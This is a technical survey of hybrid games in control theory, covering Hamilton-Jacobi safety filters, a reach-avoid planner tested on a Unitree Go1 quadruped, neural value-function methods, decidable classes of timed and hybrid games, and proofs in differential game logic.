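Zeno behaviour can still produce a false answer. In the example with two freely switchable copies of mode A, where the iteration gave a wrong result, V = x satisfies the safety equation because the jump term is zero everywhere. The algorithm avoids this by letting δ seconds pass in every mode before it compares them. As Borquez and colleagues acknowledge, this makes V only approximate.

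### Filters and reach-avoid tubes

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, use the value function to build a safety filter, a practical form of the least restrictive controller. Another controller, designed for speed or convenience, proposes a switch and a continuous input. The filter looks up V at the state the switch would lead to. If V is negative there, the filter replaces the proposed switch with the one that has the highest value. After the switch, it leaves the proposed continuous input unchanged while V is above zero and applies the optimal safe input when V reaches zero. They prove that the state then never leaves the safe set, whatever the other controller proposes.

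The proof needs the converged V, but for some hybrid systems the backward computation never converges. It converged in both test cases. One is a satellite whose thrusters run for 60 seconds and then stay off for 300 seconds while they cool. The filter supervised a controller that did nothing, and it fired the thrusters early enough to miss every obstacle. Each decision took about 0.2 milliseconds.

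A filter keeps the system safe but does not get it anywhere. The second use is a reach-avoid tube, the set of states from which the controller can reach a goal in time without entering the failure set on the way. Inside Sᵢ the equation becomes

min { minⱼ V(Rᵢⱼ(x), qⱼ, t) − V, max [ −l(x) − V, min ( g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_d min_u ∇V·fᵢ ) ] } = 0,

with V = max(g, −l) at the end and the same rule for forced switches as before. The jump term stands outside the comparison with l, so a state already in the failure set counts as a success if a reset could carry it out. This does no harm where switches leave the position unchanged, but a model with position resets needs an extra check.

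### A quadruped on an obstacle course

Borquez and colleagues tested the reach-avoid tube on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The course had poles to weave through, a slope, an overhang to crawl under and a slippery patch, and the robot had one gait for each kind of terrain. Their planner tracks only position, heading and forward speed, and allows for a disturbance of up to 0.5 metres per second, while a separate low-level controller moves the legs. The grid had 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points, and computing a 90-second horizon took about seven hours on a laptop processor. During a run, each look-up took about a millisecond.

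In simulation, they compared the planner with three others that plan only a short way ahead, running each 100 times at each disturbance level. The table gives the share of goal-reaching runs that had no collision.

| Disturbance (m/s) | Reach-avoid tube | Model predictive control | Same, with barrier constraints | Sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 84% | 90% | 17% |
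| 0.4 | 81% | 48% | 44% | 15% |

Model predictive control replans at every step, here over a 2.5-second horizon, and barrier constraints limit how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The tube has the advantage because it accounts for the whole course in advance.

Its 81 per cent needs explaining, since the injected disturbance of 0.4 is below the 0.5 that the guarantee allows for. Borquez and colleagues attribute the collisions to the legs not following the planner's commands exactly, which adds to this disturbance and can push the total past the bound. In these collisions the robot went 4.8 centimetres into an obstacle on average, less than the 10-centimetre grid spacing. So the guarantee holds for the simplified model, but applies to the robot only if the disturbance bound covers everything the model leaves out.

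The real robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials with each of two low-level controllers, even though people pushed and dragged it. When someone pulled it back towards the overhang, the planner switched to crawling again. In the same team's 2023 experiments, the robot sometimes collided because its estimate of its own position was wrong. The new trials used external cameras to track it.

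The experiments test switching only lightly. The terrain largely determines the gait, and no opponent competes over the choice of mode. Borquez and colleagues say the behaviour is the same whether the switches are modelled as controlled or forced.

### Why grids run out

A grid with M points along each of n continuous dimensions has Mⁿ points. Borquez and colleagues give the total work for N modes as order T · N² · Mⁿ / δ. Doubling the number of modes quadruples the work, while each extra dimension multiplies it by M. At 100 points per dimension, a grid needs a million values per mode in three dimensions and a trillion in six.

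This is why the quadruped planner has four dimensions and only five grid points for speed. The angles and speeds of the twelve joints alone make 24 dimensions, and five points along each would give about 6 × 10¹⁶ grid points. Designers therefore simplify the model and treat whatever they left out as a disturbance. This makes the answer more cautious, but in the simulations it was not always cautious enough.

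### Neural value functions

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training draws random states and times, computes how far the estimate is from satisfying the HJI equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It needs no examples of correct values. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), memory use and the computation needed for training depend mainly on how complicated V is, rather than on the number of dimensions.

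The largest tests have far too many dimensions for a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing the slope of V, which neural networks often get wrong near kinks. The method tries each input at its two extremes, compares the resulting values, and trains the network backward from the end in short time windows. On an 80-dimensional network problem with a known solution, it wrongly counted about 2 per cent of the failing states as successes. In simulated races on tracks not used in training, a filter built on the method prevented every collision in 50 trials, while the unfiltered controller crashed in 48 per cent.

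A trained network lacks the guarantee of a grid method, whose errors shrink in a known way as the grid gets finer. The network's error can be large in states that training did not sample. Where V is too low, the controller is needlessly cautious, but where V is too high, it treats losing states as safe.

Standard training penalises overestimates and underestimates of V equally. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a six-dimensional version of the aircraft pursuit game, for which they could compute the true answer. DeepReach's estimate was too high at about half of all states, and it classified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. The *ConDR* method builds the network so that V can never exceed l, and trains it to satisfy the equation with a margin ε on the safe side. A further term in the training objective stops the network from classifying every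 state as unsafe, which it otherwise does. With this method, the share of unsafe states classified as safe fell to 0.06 per cent.

They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never lies above the true V, and lies below it by at most ε times the time remaining. But the network only approximates that solution. In simulated plays against a trained adversary, started from states known to be safe, 16 per cent ended in a collision without a filter, 9.8 per cent with DeepReach's filter and 7.8 per cent with theirs. With an exact V there would have been no collisions, apart from any due to time-step errors.

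Researchers have tried to recover part of the guarantee after training. If the network's error in the HJI equation is at most δ everywhere, then raising the safety threshold from 0 to δT gives a valid safe set. Givens and colleagues estimate δ from 200,000 random samples, which gives 99.9 per cent confidence that the bound holds on 99 per cent of the sampled states and times. This is less reassuring in a game, because nothing prevents the adversary from steering into the remaining 1 per cent.

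*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) describes a stricter check in which a logic solver searches for any state and time that violate the bound. In one run, the solver certified a bound of 0.3, found a counterexample to 0.27 within 22 seconds, and certified 0.27 after further training. A certified bound is proven for every state, but the formulas grow with the network, so in practice the network has to be small.

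Neither Givens and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested a system that switches modes. A hybrid value function V has a separate branch for each mode, with kinks wherever jumping becomes better than waiting, and networks have trouble with slopes at those kinks. Borquez and colleagues list neural methods for high-dimensional hybrid systems as future work.

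## Classes of hybrid games that can be solved exactly

Grids and neural networks only approximate the winning region, and the backward iteration may never stop. For some restricted classes of hybrid games, finding the winner is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every game in the class. The problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists, although particular games in the class may still be easy to solve.

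### Why no algorithm solves every hybrid game

The simplest question about a hybrid automaton is reachability, or whether the system can ever enter a given mode. A game in which the adversary has no moves is a reachability question, so if reachability is undecidable for a class of automata, games on that class are undecidable too.

The proof that reachability is undecidable shows that a hybrid automaton can imitate a two-counter machine. A two-counter machine is a program with two whole-number counters that can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or branch if it is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will halt.

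One simple encoding stores the counter value n as x = 2⁻ⁿ, so that 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding 1 to the counter halves x. To do this, the automaton uses a spare variable y that starts at 0. It enters a mode with x' = −1 and y' = 1/2 and leaves when x = 0, at which point y is half of the old x. A second mode, with y' = −1 and x' = 1, moves the value back into x. Setting y' = 2 in the first mode doubles x instead, which subtracts 1 from the counter. The counter is zero when x = 1. Another variable stores the second counter and stays constant in these modes. With a few modes for each instruction, the automaton can reach the mode for "halt" exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem.

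All the motion here is in straight lines. The encoding works because x keeps its value while its rate changes. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that reachability is undecidable even for automata with only clocks, which always run at rate 1, and one stopwatch, which can also pause.

*On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata* studies timed systems with procedures that can call themselves, under a limit on total time. Its proof of undecidability needs five clocks with one player, but only three when an adversary is added.

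### Timed games and their regions

In a timed game, every continuous variable is a clock. A jump may reset a clock to zero, and guards compare clocks only with whole numbers. The players cannot influence the flow, so they choose only which jump to make and when. Asarin, Maler and their co-authors proved that safety and reachability are decidable for these games, according to *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025).

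In a survey of timed and hybrid control, Bouyer and Chevalier work through a small game with two clocks, x and y, which both start at 0. The controller must reach Goal.

| Mode | Controller's jump | Adversary's jump |
|---|---|---|
| Start | to Middle at any time, resetting y to 0 | to Trap when y > 2 |
| Middle | to Goal when x > 2 | to Trap when y > 1 |

The controller must jump to Middle by time 2, and it then has one safe second there. Since x has to pass 2 within that second, the jump must come after time 1. The controller can therefore win by jumping to Middle at any time after 1 and up to 2. For example, it can jump to Middle at 1.5 and to Goal at 2.25.

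A program reaches the same answer by grouping the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many regions. Two readings belong to the same region if they agree on three things:

- the whole-number part of each clock, except that all values above the largest constant used for that clock (here 2) count as the same;
- which clocks show an exact whole number;
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts, which determines which clock reaches its next whole number first.

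This gives 44 regions in each mode of the example. Any two readings in the same region allow the same jumps, and as time passes the clocks go through the same regions in the same order. The program can therefore replace the readings with regions. Each pass of the iteration then adds or removes whole regions, so the iteration must stop.

Since x and y are equal throughout Start, play there passes through only six regions.

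| Region when the controller jumps | What happens in Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| x = y = 0, 0 < x = y < 1, or x = y = 1 | y passes 1 no later than x passes 2 | Adversary |
| 1 < x = y < 2, or x = y = 2 | x passes 2 while y is below 1 | Controller |
| x and y both above 2 | the adversary may already have jumped to Trap | Adversary |

Knowing the winning region does not always give the controller a usable rule. Bouyer and Chevalier point out that their computed rule, to wait at x = 2 and jump when x > 2, does not specify exactly when to jump, because there is no first instant after 2. The designer has to choose a value, such as 2.25.

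The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Bouyer and Chevalier report that safety and reachability games on timed automata are EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. If the goal is a formula of linear temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, and the worst-case time is doubly exponential. The game is undecidable for some kinds of goals, including those given by a general timed automaton that describes the acceptable plays.

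Practical tools store zones rather than individual regions. A zone is a set described by inequalities such as x ≤ 5 and y − x ≥ 3, and it can cover many regions. Uppaal TiGA, released in 2005, uses zones to work forward from the starting state.

### Winning by stopping time

A player who can always move first may be able to stop time from advancing. *A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game with one clock x in which the controller can jump to its goal whenever x > 0, and the adversary can reset x to 0 at any moment. If the adversary keeps resetting x without letting any time pass, the controller can never jump. The adversary wins only through this Zeno behaviour, which no physical system could carry out.

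Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2003. In each round, both players propose a delay and an action, and the proposal with the shorter delay takes effect. If time goes on without limit, the controller wins if it meets the ordinary goal and loses otherwise. If the total time stays bounded, the controller is blamed and loses if its proposals took effect infinitely often, and wins otherwise.

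Under this rule the controller wins the game with the resets by proposing delays of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. To keep resetting x, the adversary must propose a delay at least as short each time, so the total time stays below 1 and the adversary is to blame. Proposing the same delay ε every time would not work, because the adversary could answer with ε/2 forever and time would go on without limit.

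The rule also has an odd consequence, which Geeraerts and colleagues correct. Suppose the controller has no action of its own and is waiting for an event that the adversary must produce within one second. The controller still has to propose delays, and they must add up to less than a second. The adversary proposes longer ones, so the controller's proposals always take effect and the controller is blamed for stopping time. The corrected rule lets a player without an available action pass, and no player is blamed for a wait long enough to leave the current clock region.

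These changes let Geeraerts and colleagues build the first implemented solver for timed parity games. A parity goal assigns a number to every mode, and the controller wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Such goals can express requirements about endless operation, whereas earlier tools handled only safety and reachability goals.

A timed game with blame rules can still be reduced to a finite game. *Timed Parity Games* (2010) adds a clock that resets each time it reaches 1, a flag that marks each reset, and a flag for blame. Time goes on without limit exactly when the clock resets infinitely often, so a finite game can record everything the rules need.

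### Rates between constant bounds

Rectangular games go beyond clocks by letting each variable's rate vary between constant bounds. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. Their positive result for one player requires an initialised automaton, in which any jump that changes a variable's rate bounds also resets the variable. This rules out the counter encoding described above.

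Initialised rectangular automata reduce to timed automata. A variable that starts at 0 and rises at 1 to 3 units per second lies between t and 3t after t seconds. The reduction therefore tracks only the lowest and highest possible values, each of which behaves like a clock after rescaling. Henzinger and colleagues turn n variables into 2n + 1 clocks this way. Guards may not compare two variables with different rate bounds, because their clocks would be scaled differently.

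With an adversary, whether a hybrid game can be solved exactly depends on how precisely the controller can time its moves. The table combines results reported by Bouyer and Chevalier and by Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues in *Specifications for decidable hybrid games* (2012).

| Controller's power in a rectangular game | Can an algorithm find the winner? |
|---|---|
| It acts at regular intervals of known length | Yes, for safety |
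| It acts at regular intervals of unknown length | No |
| It chooses jumps but cannot limit how long it waits | Yes, if initialised |
| It chooses both the jump and the moment | No, even if initialised |

A one-clock example in *O-Minimal Hybrid Reachability Games* (Bouyer, Brihaye and Chevalier, 2009) shows how much it matters whether the controller can choose its delay. The controller can jump to its goal only while the clock x is between 2 and 5. If it can choose its delay, it wins by waiting three seconds and then jumping. If it can only choose to wait, without setting how long, x may pass 5 before the controller can move again, and the controller then loses. The decidable version of the rectangular game thus gives the controller less power.

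### Jumps that erase the past

O-minimal games allow curved flows, such as polynomial ones, and restrict the jumps instead. Every jump is a strong reset, meaning that it gives all variables new values that do not depend on the old ones. These resets divide a play into independent pieces. Since the automaton has finitely many jumps, a new piece can begin in only finitely many ways.

The model must also be definable in an o-minimal structure, a mathematical language in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals, so a trajectory crosses the boundary of a guard only finitely often. A variable that follows sin t forever does not qualify, because it is positive on infinitely many separate intervals. Bouyer and colleagues proved that the winner is computable whenever the underlying theory is decidable, as it is for real numbers with addition and multiplication.

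Bouyer and colleagues could not simply reuse the grouping that works for timed games, which treats states as equivalent if they can reach the same groups, regardless of how long it takes. In their example, two points lie on parallel lines that alternate forever between good stretches, where the controller can win, and bad stretches, where the adversary can win. The grouping treats the points as equivalent because both can reach both kinds of stretch, but the controller wins only from the point that meets a good stretch first. Their proof instead labels each state with the sequence of regions ahead of it.

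Vladimerou and colleagues later found that the simpler grouping is correct if every trajectory meets the groups in a fixed order and never returns to one it has left. The endless alternation in the example breaks this condition, and o-minimality guarantees it.

### STORMED games

Strong resets are a severe restriction, since a vehicle does not forget its position when it changes mode. STORMED games, which Vladimerou and colleagues introduced, let jumps keep such information. The letters stand for the following conditions, which refer to a fixed direction φ in the state space:

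- **S**: the guards are separable, with at least a distance d between any two.
- **T**: the flows are time-independent, so the motion from a state does not depend on when the system gets there.
- **O**: the model is definable in an o-minimal structure.
- **RM**: resets and flows are monotonic, so any movement makes progress along φ of at least a fixed fraction ε of the distance covered.
- **ED**: the guards are ends-delimited, meaning that they all lie between two limits b₋ and b₊ along φ.

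Together these conditions limit the number of jumps, because going from one guard to another covers a distance of at least d and so uses at least εd of the available range b₊ − b₋. A play can therefore make only about (b₊ − b₋)/(εd) such moves, and a finite grouping of the states is enough.

Their example is an aircraft joining another on its final approach. The joining aircraft may speed up, slow down or hold its speed before it turns onto the runway line, and it must end up a safe distance from the other. Progress along the route gives the direction φ. Only distance along the route matters, so Vladimerou and colleagues replace the curved turn with a straight segment of the same length. This removes the trigonometric functions and makes the problem decidable.

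In o-minimal and STORMED games where time spent in each mode has a cost, an algorithm can also find the lowest-cost strategy that guarantees reaching a goal. The same problem is undecidable for timed games, so these classes cannot be ranked in a single order of difficulty.

The two-mode example belongs to none of these classes. Its jumps change how fast x can move but do not reset it, and the controller may need to make round trips forever. Such a game needs either an iteration that might not stop or a proof in a logic such as dGL.

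### Linear hybrid systems and a corrected algorithm

Linear hybrid automata are more general than rectangular ones, and safety games on them are undecidable. The backward iteration can still solve some of these games, provided it computes Reach correctly. Wong-Toi's method computed Reach incorrectly when the controller's escape set consisted of several convex pieces.

The correction in *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli, 2011) builds the adversary's winning paths backward from its target. It divides the space outside the escape set into convex pieces. Each round adds the points from which a straight line within one piece leads to points already collected. Straight lines are enough because Wong-Toi had proved that a finite chain of them can replace any path. No chain needs to use the same piece twice, so the number of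 rounds cannot exceed the number of pieces.

One test of the tool PHAVer+ used two connected water tanks with three valves. The controller can operate a valve only once per second, and must keep both levels between 0 and 8 while rain adds at most 1 unit per second and evaporation removes at most 0.5. The procedure stopped after five passes, which took 11 seconds. With all valves closed and the one-second wait just beginning, the safe levels run from 0.5 to 7, which leaves exactly enough room for one second of maximum rain or evaporation.

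### When the controller cannot see everything

All the positive results so far assume that the controller sees the whole state and every move. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which the controller needs this information. A point leaves the origin at speed 1 in a direction θ chosen by the adversary, and the controller must act before the point reaches a spiral that crosses its path at distance θ. A controller that sees the direction can act after θ/2 seconds, but if it can't see the direction, any delay it chooses is too long for some θ. O-minimal games with this kind of hidden motion are still decidable.

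Hidden moves are a more serious obstacle, because even timed games become undecidable when the adversary has actions that the controller cannot observe, as Bouyer and Chevalier show. In their proof for safety games, the controller must write out the run of a two-counter machine, one step per second. If the first counter holds 5, the controller plays the action a₁ five times within that second. Any number of actions fits into a second, so the counters can grow without limit. To show that the first counter has not changed, the controller must repeat each a₁ exactly one second later.

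The adversary's hidden move starts a check. It picks one a₁, starts a clock, and sends the play to a bad mode if no a₁ follows exactly one second later. A controller that saw the check begin would have to be accurate only while it lasted. Since it cannot see this, it must be accurate all the time. The controller also has to declare at the start how many steps the machine will need, and it loses if the machine has not halted by then. It can therefore win exactly when the machine halts. (Zeno plays count as losses, so the controller cannot escape by stopping time.)

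The problem becomes decidable again if the designer fixes in advance how many clocks the controller has and which constants it can compare them with. Bouyer and Chevalier report that, for goals given as deterministic timed automata, the problem is then 2EXPTIME-complete.

### Acting only on triggers

*Trigger-Based Discretization of Hybrid Games for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hamarneh and Schwammberger, 2025) limits when players act but leaves the guards and resets unrestricted. Each player commits to a trigger, a condition that prompts its next action, whereas in an ordinary hybrid game a player may jump at any moment the guard allows.

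Each player has a trigger, which is a condition such as x ≥ 2. The system evolves continuously until some player's trigger is true. Every player whose trigger is true then picks an action and a new trigger from a finite list, while the others do nothing. A trigger must have a first moment at which it becomes true, so x ≥ 2 is allowed and x > 2 is not.

The example has three robots in a warehouse with crossing aisles. A robot needs to act when the free space ahead shrinks to its braking distance, or when it reaches the intersection where it wants to turn. (The printed example joins these conditions with "and", but either one should be enough.) At the first event, the red and blue robots reach their intersections at the same moment and turn, while the green robot carries on.

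Nothing can happen between triggers, so the discrete version of the game skips the time between them. Each state has finitely many successors, so play can reach only countably many states. Hamarneh and Schwammberger state that a player has a winning strategy in the discrete game exactly when it has one in the hybrid game with triggers. They exclude Zeno wins with the same ticks and blame as in timed games.

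The equivalence does not hold for the original game without triggers, because the list of triggers may leave out moves a player needs. In the Start and Middle game, a controller whose only trigger for leaving Start is x ≥ 1 jumps at time 1 and loses. A controller with the trigger x ≥ 1.5, followed by x ≥ 2.25, wins. The flows must also follow differential equations with known solutions, so the adversary cannot disturb the motion continuously as wind would.

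A countable game can still be infinite, and Hamarneh and Schwammberger note that reachability remains undecidable in their countable game. They propose making it finite with a time limit, which would work only if no play could contain infinitely many actions within that limit.

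## Proving who wins with differential game logic

When no algorithm is sure to find the winner, a person can still prove who wins, with a computer checking each step. Differential game logic (dGL) is a formal language for stating and proving such results. In *Differential Game Logic*, Platzer (2014) writes a hybrid game as a short program and adds formulas about which player can win it. The logic combines Rohit Parikh's 1983 logic of discrete games with the earlier differential dynamic logic (dL), which covers hybrid systems without an opponent.

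### Angel, Demon and seven kinds of game

The players are traditionally called Angel and Demon, regardless of their motives. The designer decides which one represents the controller. If α is a game and φ is a condition on the state, the formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy that makes φ true at the end of α, whatever Demon does. The formula [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy that makes φ true at the end of α, whatever Angel does. The rules of α, including who makes which choice, are the same in both formulas.

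Seven constructs are enough to build every game. The table's last two columns give the condition under which each player can achieve φ.

| Game | How the players play it | ⟨game⟩φ: Angel can achieve φ if | [game]φ: Demon can achieve φ if |
|---|---|---|---|
| x := e (assignment) | x takes the value e | φ holds with e in place of x | φ holds with e in place of x |
| x' = f & Q (differential equation) | Angel chooses how long x flows, but may not leave Q | φ holds at some moment she can reach | φ holds at every moment she can reach |
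| ?Q (test) | Angel loses at once unless Q holds | Q and φ hold | φ holds or Q fails |
| α ∪ β (choice) | Angel picks α or β | ⟨α⟩φ or ⟨β⟩φ | [α]φ and [β]φ |
| α; β (sequence) | α, then β | ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩φ | [α][β]φ |
| α* (repetition) | Angel decides before each round of α whether to play it or stop | φ, or ⟨α⟩⟨α*⟩φ | φ, and [α][α*]φ |
| αᵈ (role swap) | Angel and Demon exchange all their choices in α | [α]φ | ⟨α⟩φ |

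Demon gets choices only through the role swap. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) gives a simple rule for reading nested games: a choice inside an odd number of role swaps belongs to Demon, and any other choice belongs to Angel. The common abbreviation α ∩ β, in which Demon picks α or β, stands for (αᵈ ∪ βᵈ)ᵈ.

*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, the game (v := 1 ∩ v := −1); x' = v. Demon chooses whether x will rise or fall, and Angel then chooses for how long. The formula with the goal x ≠ 0 in Demon's modality is true exactly when x ≠ 0 at the start, because Demon can then move x away from zero. If x = 0 at the start, Angel wins by choosing a duration of zero.

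The players take turns, and games in which both steer continuously need the extension in *Differential Hybrid Games*.

Platzer shows that even the condition Q on a flow can be replaced. Angel flows forward without any condition, then Demon copies the state and runs the copy backward along the same path to any moment he likes. If Q fails at that moment, Angel loses. Hybrid systems have no equivalent because they have no opponent to check Q.

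### Winning regions and endless play

The table shows how to compute winning regions by backward induction, working back from the goal. Write Win(α, X) for the set of states from which Angel can force α to end in X. For a sequence α; β, one first finds Win(β, X), then uses that set as the goal for α. Demon's winning region for X is the set of states from which Angel cannot force α to end outside X.

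Repetition is harder because Angel may need any number of rounds. Platzer defines Win(α*, X) as the smallest set Z that contains both X and Win(α, Z). Demon's region for a repetition is the largest set in which he can keep his goal true round after round. The controller's safe set W* is an example of such a region.

The word "smallest" determines who wins if play could go on forever. Let α be x := 0 ∩ x := 1, and suppose that Angel wants α* to end with x = 0. If x = 0 at the start, she wins by stopping before the first round. Otherwise, Demon can pick x := 1 every time, so x is never 0. If endless play were allowed, neither player would win, but dGL requires Angel to stop eventually, so she loses.

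With this convention, every game is determined, meaning that from each state either Angel can achieve φ or Demon can achieve its opposite, but never both. Platzer proves this construct by construct, checking that the two players' winning regions are complements. The proof needs no Isaacs condition because the players never choose at the same instant. A designer who wants to model simultaneous choices must therefore decide who goes first.

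The regions exist, but computing them can take more than infinitely many steps. In one of Platzer's examples, Angel wants to bring x into the range 0 ≤ x < 1. In each round she can either subtract 1 from x or add 1. If she adds 1, Demon may then let x rise for as long as he likes. Backward induction proceeds as follows:

1. The first pass adds the states from which one subtraction reaches the goal, which gives 0 ≤ x < 2. After n passes the region is 0 ≤ x < n + 1.
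2. The union of all these finite passes is x ≥ 0. It is not yet the full region. From x = −0.5, Angel can add 1, and Demon can then push x to any value from 0.5 upward. She wins from each of those values, but the number of subtractions she needs depends on Demon, so no finite pass includes −0.5.
3. The next pass, after infinitely many, starts from x ≥ 0 and adds the states from −1 up to 0. Each further pass adds one more unit, so another infinite series of passes is necessary to cover every negative number.

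Ordinals extend counting past infinity, and ω is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. This example needs ω·2 passes, while a hybrid system without an opponent never needs more than ω. For hybrid games in general, Platzer proves that no ordinal below the Church–Kleene ordinal is enough. That ordinal is larger than every ordinal a computer program can describe, so no program can carry out the recipe directly in every case.

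### The rules of proof

Proofs avoid counting passes. Most of the rules come straight from the table. A formula about a choice, for instance, becomes two formulas about smaller games. As *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) notes, the axiom for repetition only unrolls one round, so a separate rule is necessary to remove the loop altogether. In its most useful form, the rule concerns a condition J, called an invariant:

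if J → [α]J holds in every state, then J → [α*]J.

If Demon can keep J true for one round from any state where it holds, he can keep it true for any number of rounds. The remaining step is to check that J implies the goal. The rule for a differential equation substitutes its solution and covers all durations at once. If the equation has no usable solution, the proof needs a differential invariant, which is a condition that the flow preserves. One can verify that the flow preserves it from the rates of change.

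Platzer proves that the rules are sound, which means that they prove only true formulas. They cannot prove every true formula, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but Platzer also proves that they are relatively complete: they prove every valid dGL formula if all the truths of a second logic L are assumed. L must be able to express an equivalent of every dGL formula, and the equivalences for differential equations must be provable. One suitable L is a logic of differential equations extended with smallest and largest sets of the kind used for repetition.

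This means that no rule is missing for choices, tests, sequences, repetition or role swaps. But it gives no procedure for finding a proof, and no procedure can decide which statements of L are true, because L can express every question about who wins a hybrid game. The completeness proof also shows that, apart from the arithmetic, the hard steps are finding invariants for loops and differential equations.

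### Rules that fail once there is an opponent

In dL, [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α. In dGL, it means that Demon has a strategy to achieve φ. Several familiar rules depend on the first meaning and are unsound in dGL, and Platzer gives a small counterexample for each.

If every run ends with φ₁ and every run ends with φ₂, then every run ends with both, but a player's guarantees in a game cannot always be combined this way. If Demon chooses between x := 1 and x := 0, and the game then sets y := 0, he can ensure either x = 1 or x = y, but not both. Similarly, a pilot who can avoid either of two aircraft may be unable to avoid both, so a designer has to prove the combined goal.

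A condition that always holds is also no longer guaranteed to hold after the game, because Demon may lose before the end by failing a test. If the game is just a test that Demon can never pass, he cannot achieve even the goal "true".

The most likely mistake in a proof is to use the induction principle for hybrid systems, which requires a round to preserve J only in the states the system can reach. This principle is unsound for games. Suppose J is x = 1, the game starts with x = 1 and a = 1, and in each round Demon either sets x := a and then a := 0, or sets x := 0. Angel decides when to stop. Demon can ensure that, whenever she stops, either J is false or he could preserve it for one more round. If she stops immediately, he could preserve J by playing x := a. If she continues, he plays x := 0, so J is false and there is nothing to preserve. Yet he cannot keep x = 1 for two rounds, because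 a is 0 after he first plays x := a. The induction rule stated earlier avoids this mistake by requiring that Demon can preserve J from every state where it holds. That requirement fails here because he cannot preserve J when x = 1 and a = 0.

A related failure explains the infinite passes. If Demon may add 1 to y as many times as he likes before stopping, some whole number n will always exceed y afterwards, but no n chosen in advance is sure to be large enough. Proofs that begin by fixing the number of rounds can therefore fail for games that Angel wins.

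### The two-mode example as a formula

In the two-mode example, the controller must keep x above 0, so it plays Demon, and the adversary plays Angel. Basic dGL has no continuous inputs, so the formula uses the worst-case rates. Against d = −2, the controller's best rate is x' = −1 in mode A and x' = 1 in mode B. A weaker push by the adversary would leave x higher.

Let m be 0 in mode A and 1 in mode B, and let ε be the longest time the controller may have to wait before its next decision. The parts of the game are:

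- **jump** is x := x − 1; z := 0; m := 1.
- **stay** is t := 0; x' = −1, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε.
- **inA** is ?m = 0; (jump ∩ stay).
- **inB** is ?m = 1; x' = 1, z' = 1; (?true ∪ (?z ≥ T; m := 0)).
- **round** is inA ∪ inB.

In mode A, Demon chooses between jumping and staying, but Angel decides how long a stay lasts, up to ε. If Demon controlled the duration, he could choose zero every time and x would never fall. In mode B, Angel lets time pass and then either does nothing or, if the clock has reached T, returns to A. She can also end the game after any flow, so x must be above 0 at every moment.

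As before, c is the time left before the adversary may end mode B. The invariant J is the winning region that the backward iteration found:

(m = 0 and x > 1) or (m = 1 and x > 0 and x + c > 1).

The claim is

T ≥ 1 ∧ ε > 0 ∧ J → [round*] x > 0.

J implies x > 0 in both modes. By the induction rule, it remains to show that Demon can preserve J for one round.

1. **Mode A.** Here x > 1. Demon has a choice, so it is enough that one option preserves J, and he jumps. The jump makes c equal to T, so the proof must show that x − 1 > 0 and x − 1 + T > 1. Both follow from x > 1 and T ≥ 1.
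2. **Mode B, without a return.** After t seconds x has risen by t, while c has fallen by at most t. So x is still above 0 and x + c is still above 1.
3. **Mode B, with a return.** Angel passes the test only if z ≥ T, and then c = 0. Since x + c > 1, x is above 1, which is what J requires in mode A.

The proof also works for the original game if the controller sets u = 1 in A and u = 3 in B, because J has no upper limit on x.

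T enters only in step 1. When T is less than 1, a jump from just above 1 breaks J. This does not prove that the controller loses, since a different invariant might work. To settle the matter, one proves that Angel wins:

T < 1 ∧ ε > 0 → ⟨round*⟩ x ≤ 0.

Angel makes every stay last ε seconds and ends mode B as soon as she is allowed to. Let δ be the smaller of ε and 1 − T, and let p equal x in mode A and x + c + δ/2 in mode B. A stay lowers p by ε, a jump lowers it by 1 − T − δ/2, and a return to A lowers it by δ/2. Each round therefore lowers p by at least δ/2, so p is 0 or less after at most 2p/δ rounds, rounded up, where p in the bound is its starting value. Since x is never larger than p, x is then 0 or less too. The backward iteration would never end, but this argument covers every starting point at once, for every ε.

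### From a proof to a controller

A classical proof that the controller has a winning strategy need not show what that strategy is. Platzer points out that dGL can even define games that a player can win, but only with strategies outside a large class of definable strategies.

*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) describes constructive dGL (CdGL), a stricter version of the logic in which a proof that a player wins can be read as a program that plays the winning strategy. Different proofs give different programs. In the proof for the two-mode example, Demon jumps whenever there is a choice, so the program jumps as soon as it is in mode A. A second proof could give a program that spends more time in A. It would stay whenever x is known to exceed 1 + ε, since x would still be above 1 at the end of the stay, and jump otherwise.

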